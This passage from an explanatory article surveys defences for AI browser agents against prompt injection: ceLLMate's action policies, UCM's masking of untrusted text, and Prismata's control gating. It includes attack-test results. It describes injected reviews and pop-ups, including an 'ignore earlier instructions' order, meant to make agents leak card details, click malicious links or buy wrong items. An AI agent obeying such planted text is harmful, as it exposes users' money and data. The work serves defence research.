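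The agent could also spend $98 without breaking the per-order limit by placing two orders of $49. To prevent this, ceLLMate can count requests and permit only one order. The limit can also fail if the agent adds an item and orders immediately, because the page may still show the old total. The paper's interim solution is to slow the agent down until the page has updated.

The policy would limit what Eve could achieve with a hostile review. She couldn't get the agent to post Alice's card details in a reply if no policy permitted posting on the site. She might still persuade it to buy the wrong bow for $45, because the rule checks the price and not the product.

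A complete policy for a site also includes an ordinary allowlist of other hosts, since pages load images and other files from them. The Amazon example lists two image hosts and two wildcards, one for Amazon's advertising system. The extension checks only the host name before permitting requests to these hosts, so this allowlist has the usual weaknesses of site lists.

### Tests of ceLLMate

The researchers tested enforcement with two GitLab tasks from WASP, commenting on an issue and upvoting one. WASP's prompt injections rarely succeed, so the researchers wrote 12 scripts that directly carried out its attackers' GitLab goals, as a completely hijacked agent might. The goals included deleting projects and stealing access keys. The model chose the right policies for both tasks, and the extension blocked all 12 attacks.

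This is a good result against a hijacked agent, and it includes the attack through GitLab's own notifications, which a proxy would miss. But every attack in the test needed an action that the chosen policies didn't permit. The researchers left out WASP's attacks on a Reddit-like forum because they mostly used ordinary comments with harmful content, and ceLLMate doesn't check the content of comments.

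A separate test measured how often models chose the correct policies for 209 shopping, travel and code-hosting tasks:

| Model | Shopping (149 tasks) | Travel (36) | Code hosts (24) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.6% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.3% | 97.2% | 100% | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.3% | 100% | 95.8% | 99.0% |

Newer models may do better, but the researchers had rewritten the tasks to name the site and state realistic limits. Real requests are often vaguer. For example, ceLLMate is designed to refuse a request to "purchase a coffee maker" because it doesn't name a shop.

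Some of the wrong policies were too strict and others too permissive. In one case, a model confused a wish list with a shopping cart, so it let the agent add a sofa to the cart but not to the list. At 97% accuracy, a company that ran 1,000 tasks a day would get about 30 wrong sets of policies each day. Filling in values was harder, and the models got both the policies and the values right in 26 to 31 of the 32 shopping tasks that needed values. A user who skims the confirmation might miss a wrong spending limit, although one confirmation for each task is much less tiring than a prompt for each click.

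To measure the delay ceLLMate adds, the researchers timed a sequence of 11 page changes on GitLab in 30 trials. The sequence took an average of 13.93 seconds without ceLLMate, 14.94 seconds (7.25% longer) with a map of 100 entries, and 16.02 seconds (15% longer) with a map of 300. Even the larger map added less than 0.2 seconds per page change, which users would hardly notice because the agent's model usually takes much longer to choose its next step.

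### The work of maintaining action lists

More precise lists usually need more entries, but the burden depends on who has to write them.

| Type of list | What one entry covers | When it needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted sites | Everything on a host | When a task needs a new site, or a listed host becomes unsafe |
| Permitted commands | A program, or one use of it | When a project needs new software |
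| Progent's task rules | A tool with certain arguments | For every task, although a model does the writing |
| Map of a site's requests | One action on one site | When the site adds or changes a feature |

Permitting GitLab on a site list takes one entry, but the researchers' handmade map of GitLab had 51 and covered only functions for managing projects. GitLab documents roughly 190 functions that other software can use. At 51 entries per site, an organisation that needed 20 sites would have 1,020 entries to maintain, and it might not learn that a site had changed until something went wrong. Even a new page layout can break a rule that reads a value from the page, as the spending limit does. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the value a permanent label.

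A site's own developers could write its map once for everyone, and they know in advance what they are about to change. *ceLLMate* argues that they already maintain similar information, including Content Security Policies. Few sites use those policies to restrict scripts, however, so the precedent is not very encouraging. The paper also argues that few sites are likely to offer special tools for agents soon, because encrypted connections took about two decades to reach a majority of websites, but maps that depend on site developers could spread just as slowly.

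Volunteers or security companies could write maps for popular sites, as others do for ad blockers. Sites that send live updates through WebSockets would still be hard to map, because messages on these connections often use a format specific to the site. The current version of ceLLMate doesn't check these messages.

Mistakes in a site's map may also be hard to notice. ceLLMate refuses requests to unrelated sites, but when a permitted site's map is incomplete or wrong, the browser has only the protection it would have had without ceLLMate. A missing entry can therefore leave a dangerous action unrestricted, much like a gap in a blocklist, while the agent's ordinary tasks continue to work.

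## Separating trusted from untrusted parts of a page

Blocking a shop's website keeps the agent from reading Eve's review but also stops Alice from getting her bow, and limiting only the agent's actions on the website still lets it read the review. Another approach, used by two research systems from July 2026, is to trust the shop's own menus and buttons but not what its customers write. Untrusted Content Masking (UCM), by Nikolić and colleagues, hides strangers' text from the agent. Prismata, by Villa, Tan and two co-authors, lets the agent read strangers' text if the task requires it, but disables buttons and links that the task doesn't need.

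### A page as a tree of elements

A browser turns a page's code into a tree called the Document Object Model (DOM). Every heading, paragraph and button is an element inside a larger element, up to a root that contains the whole page. This is a simplified tree for a bow that Alice might buy:

```
page
  header
    link: Account settings
  product
    heading: Recurve bow, $45
    button: Add to cart
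  section: Customer reviews
    review by Eve
      text: Lovely bow. [instructions to the agent]
      button: Reply
  advertisement
```

The path to an element is the chain of elements from the root down to it. The path to "Add to cart" includes the product but not Eve's review, while the path to "Reply" includes both the review section and her review.

Unlike a list of host names, the tree can separate the shop's own elements from its customers' reviews, because a shop normally displays all its reviews with the same code. One short rule, called a selector, can therefore match every review on the site, including future ones.

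### How UCM hides a review

With UCM, the shop's owner marks the elements that can contain strangers' text. Software in the browser replaces each marked element with a placeholder such as `id: review:3`, both when the page loads and when more marked elements appear later. The product, the price and the buttons stay visible to the agent, and the placeholders show where the reviews are.

Alice wants the best-reviewed bow, so the agent needs information from the reviews. It sends a question about one placeholder to a separate, quarantined model, which reads the hidden text. The agent must choose the type of answer in advance: yes or no, a whole or decimal number within a range, a date, or one option from a fixed list.

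For example, the agent might ask how positive review 3 is on a scale of 1 to 5. The software passes on the answer only if it fits the chosen type, and never passes on the quarantined model's reasoning. Even if Eve's text takes complete control of the quarantined model, the worst it can send back is a wrong number, not an instruction to reply with Alice's card details.

A yes or no answer carries one bit of information and a choice from ten options carries about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10), far too little for a web address or an instruction. An agent could in principle piece together longer text from many small answers, so UCM limits the agent to ten options per list and five questions per element in each task. The quarantined model also reads each element in a separate call, so Eve's review can't affect the scores of other reviews.

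### Tests of UCM

Nikolić and colleagues built ten websites, including a bank, a shop, a forum, an e-mail service and a job board. Each had ten tasks, half of which required information from hidden text. They tested agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the quarantined model. The agents completed about as many tasks with UCM as without it. The median cost of a task was 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost without UCM, depending on the model and the kind of task. About 15% of tasks cost less with UCM, apparently because hiding irrelevant text made the page less cluttered for the agent.

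The researchers also tried 41 kinds of task on the code host GitLab. UCM preserved most of the agents' success, but the agents gave up on four kinds of task that needed free text, such as the name of a project's main contributor. They could complete these tasks when the quarantined model was allowed to return text that a user had approved. Security then depends on the user noticing a hostile answer. The Claude Code testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which suggests that many users wouldn't notice.

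For the attack test, the researchers used 12 attacker goals from *WASP*. The original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so they wrote stronger ones and gave the agent a task that required reading the issue containing the attack. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| A warning in the agent's prompt | 8% |
| UCM | 0% |
| UCM with one element wrongly marked as trusted | 6% |

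The margins of error on the three non-zero figures were 5 to 8 percentage points, so this test is too small to show whether UCM with a labelling mistake is any better than a warning. The zero is more convincing because, with correct labels, the design left the attacker's instructions no way to reach the agent.

### How Prismata limits what the agent can click

Prismata doesn't need the shop owner to mark anything. Before the agent sees the page, a language model reads Alice's request but not the page, and decides whose content the task needs. Buying the best-reviewed bow requires the shop's content and customer reviews but no advertising, so Prismata removes the advertisement.

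Another check, the action gate, determines which controls the task needs. For each control, a model receives only Alice's request and the path to that control. Eve's review isn't on the path to "Account settings", so it can't influence the decision to disable that link.

Prismata also works down the tree from the root to determine who wrote each part. At each level, the labelling model receives an element and the elements above it, but nothing below or beside it. When it reaches a section called "Customer reviews", it labels everything inside as written by customers and makes the whole section read-only, before it receives any of Eve's text. The method adapts a 1977 security model by K. J. Biba and never gives an element more trust than the element that contains it.

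If the two checks disagree about a control, the stricter one decides:

permission = min(permission from the action gate, permission from the tree)

The agent can then read Eve's review and may treat it as true. But if it tries to click "Reply", Prismata blocks the click because the button is in a read-only section.

### How often strangers' text surrounds a control

Prismata is most vulnerable when untrusted text lies on the path to a control, because the labelling model may read that text while deciding what to permit. Villa and Tan's team examined 5,664 pages to find out how often this happens, half from an archive of popular websites and half from recordings of browsing tasks. They used language models to find untrusted content and identified 90,408 pieces.

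Only 1,086 pieces (1.2%) contained something an agent could click or fill in. In all but 94 of these, a sign such as a heading or a descriptive class name came first, so Prismata could recognise the untrusted section before reading the text. Of the 94, 79 were ordinary links, and following a link shouldn't change anything on a well-built site. The remaining 15 made up about 0.017% of all the pieces.

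These shares are less reassuring when counted by page. Each page had an average of 16 pieces of untrusted content, so there was about one piece containing a control for every five pages, and about one of the 94 harder cases for every 60. An attacker can look for such a page and post there. The counts also depend on language models having labelled the pages correctly.

### Tests of Prismata

The main tests exposed an agent running on GPT-5.4 mini to three kinds of hostile pop-up, each designed to make it click through to a malicious site.

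| Content of the pop-up | Attack success without Prismata | Attack success with Prismata | Tasks completed under attack, without and with Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of a one-click shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2%, 24.4% |
| False message that the task is complete | 92.5% | 0% | 2.3%, 24.8% |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 100% | 0% | 0%, 19.9% |
| Average | 85.5% | 0.7% | 4.5%, 23.0% |

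When there was no attack, task success fell from 29.9% to 26.6%, so the agent completed about 11% fewer tasks. The baseline is low partly because the agent used a small model.

Pop-ups like these imitate advertisements, which few tasks need, so Prismata can usually remove them. Eve's review is a harder case because Alice's task requires the agent to read reviews. The closest test used 42 attacks from *WASP*. None succeeded with Prismata, but only one succeeded without it, so the test can't show how well Prismata would deal with a persuasive review.

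### What the two systems assume

| | UCM | Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Site's owner | Must be honest | Must be honest |
| Who labels the page | The owner, or a model that sees the page's structure without its text | Language models, while the agent browses |
| What the agent learns from strangers' text | Answers of restricted types | The text itself, if the task needs it |
| Images | Hidden like text | Not covered |

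If the labels are correct, UCM protects against hostile instructions better than Prismata does, because the agent never reads them. Prismata works on sites whose owners have done nothing to help, which is nearly all sites for now. Prismata doesn't protect agents that read screenshots against instructions hidden in images.

Both systems depend on the site owner's honesty. A fraudulent shop could leave its own hostile text unmarked, and UCM would show that text to the agent. Nikolić and colleagues therefore suggest using UCM on an allowlist of trusted domains, kept by the browser's maker or the user, with weaker defences on other sites. UCM could make a longer allowlist safer, because the list's maintainers could permit an honest site even if strangers post there.

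*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds this allowlist into its rules. The system uses a site owner's labels only if the user has listed that site as trusted, and it treats everything on other sites as untrusted. Unlike UCM, it also has labels for private data. For example, a label on a saved card number can allow only the user and the shop to receive it.

Even a legitimate shop's interests may differ from its customer's. *Dark patterns* are designs that manipulate people, and *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) reports that they also affect agents, and that the most capable agents are the most vulnerable. One of its examples is a pop-up offering a free trial of a premium membership. UCM wouldn't hide such a pop-up if the shop wrote it. Prismata might disable the pop-up's button, but only if a model judged the trial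 to be outside the task.

### The work of labelling

Nikolić and colleagues needed 15 to 30 selectors per site to cover the untrusted parts of GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. In *Secure-CUA*, Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) later wrote labelling rules by hand for four test sites, and needed 18 for a forum, 24 for a shop, 66 for GitLab and 123 for a shop's administration pages. They may have needed more rules partly because they distrusted more of the content, and also hid product names and descriptions. Even so, 30 selectors probably won't be enough for some complicated sites.

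UCM's selectors are a blocklist, and like any blocklist they can have gaps that nobody notices. If the shop adds a page of customer questions but forgets to write a selector for it, the agent will read those questions in full.

A model can write the selectors instead. Nikolić and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the structure of pages with all the text removed, so that hostile text couldn't influence the model. They report that it missed about 11% of the kinds of untrusted element on GitLab, 7% on Booking.com and none on Reddit. Its selectors would be a useful first draft for an owner to correct, but the attack test shows that one missed element can be enough for an attack to succeed.

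Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, argues that even a careful owner can't label everything, because advertisers and other outside companies run scripts that add elements while the page is open. Browsers treat these elements as the site's own. Iqbal recorded which company's script had created or changed each element on 1,270 real pages, and found that browsers' usual method misses 58.7% of those created or changed by outside scripts. Chrome's plan to hide frames from unrelated origins wouldn't catch an advertisement that a script writes directly into the page. Iqbal didn't measure the labels in UCM or Prismata, so 58.7% isn't their error rate, but the owner of a page with many outside scripts would face the same difficulty.

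Prismata doesn't require anyone to maintain selectors, but the user pays for more model calls. In a test with 20 tasks, the cost rose about 47%, from $1.11 to $1.62. Prismata can often reuse earlier work because pages on the same site tend to have similar trees, and without this reuse the cost would have risen much further.

An expert in web security also labelled 20 pages by hand, taking about an hour for each. The expert would have permitted 98.7% of the elements that GPT-5.4 nano left available to the agent. But the model withheld about 17% of the elements that the expert would have permitted, which could prevent the agent from completing some tasks.

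### False answers

Restricting the type of an answer doesn't make it true. Nikolić and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to invite Marko to a GitLab project called "dotfiles". UCM hides project names because users write them, so the agent asks the quarantined model whether each project in turn is "dotfiles". If the name of an attacker's project tricks that model into answering yes, the agent invites Marko to the wrong project, even though every answer had the right type and inviting Marko was part of the task.

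This attack is harder than ordinary prompt injection because the attacker would have to guess the task and fit the trick into a project name. The researchers suggest asking about all the projects at once and treating more than one yes as a sign of tampering.

Zverev and colleagues tested UCM against an attacker who could choose every answer the quarantined model gave. They used 56 attacks on 28 linked websites, and 4.6–6.8% succeeded, depending on the agent's model. This is consistent with the earlier 0%, because the earlier attacks had to trick a real model and the new set also included attempts to leak private data, which UCM doesn't try to prevent. Zverev also helped develop UCM, so this isn't an independent replication.

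Researchers disagree about how strictly to check short answers. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes an option in FIDES, a related system, that lets yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list past a security check because their influence is limited. The developers of FIDES left the option off in their own tests. Even a yes-or-no answer can do harm if it decides whether an agent makes a payment.

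Fixing the agent's plan in advance doesn't fully solve the problem either. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that if a plan has two branches, false data can still determine which one the agent follows. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly uses formal methods to find that labels aren't enough for every plan if they track untrusted data but not the decisions based on it.

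Choudhary and colleagues criticise UCM for restricting the form of an answer but not what the agent does with it. In their system, the agent writes a short program for each step before anyone reads the hidden text. The program fixes the questions and how the agent may use each answer. It can also copy a review into a form without the agent reading it, which matters because 47.6% of the questions in their tests needed free text. Agents completed 53.55% of ordinary tasks this way, compared with 55.12% without protection, but took about three times as long. The researchers acknowledge that the answers can still be wrong.

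### Fake reviews

If Eve sells bows, she can post a review praising her own bow, and the agent may buy it because Alice asked for the best-reviewed one. The review doesn't need to give the agent any instructions. Villa and Tan leave this problem to the websites that moderate reviews. Choudhary and colleagues add that Prismata doesn't control how a review influences the agent's choice among the buttons it may still use.

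UCM limits the effect of each review but not the number of reviews. Suppose a bow has nine honest reviews with an average score of 3. One fake review with a score of 5 raises the average to 3.2, and nine such reviews raise it to 4. The agent may not need to ask about the reviews, because the shop may display its own average rating. In their test of automatic labelling, Nikolić and colleagues told the model to treat such averages as trusted, although strangers' ratings determine them.

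Agents are easy to influence in this way. In an *AgentLAB* (2026) experiment, persuasive text on search and product pages led shopping agents to choose items two to three times as expensive, although their instructions hadn't changed. One agent bought an item for $49.99 after seeing another for $13.71. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites an earlier study, ABxLab, which found that prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive messages had large and predictable effects on agents' choices.

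Removing the fake reviews would help, but *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor models can distinguish them from real ones. *ANTIDOTE* (2026) describes a way to reduce their influence without identifying them. The method combines claims about a product's actual features, so repeating vague praise adds little weight. A seller could still invent specific claims. For an expensive purchase, the agent could show Alice its preferred bows and let her choose.
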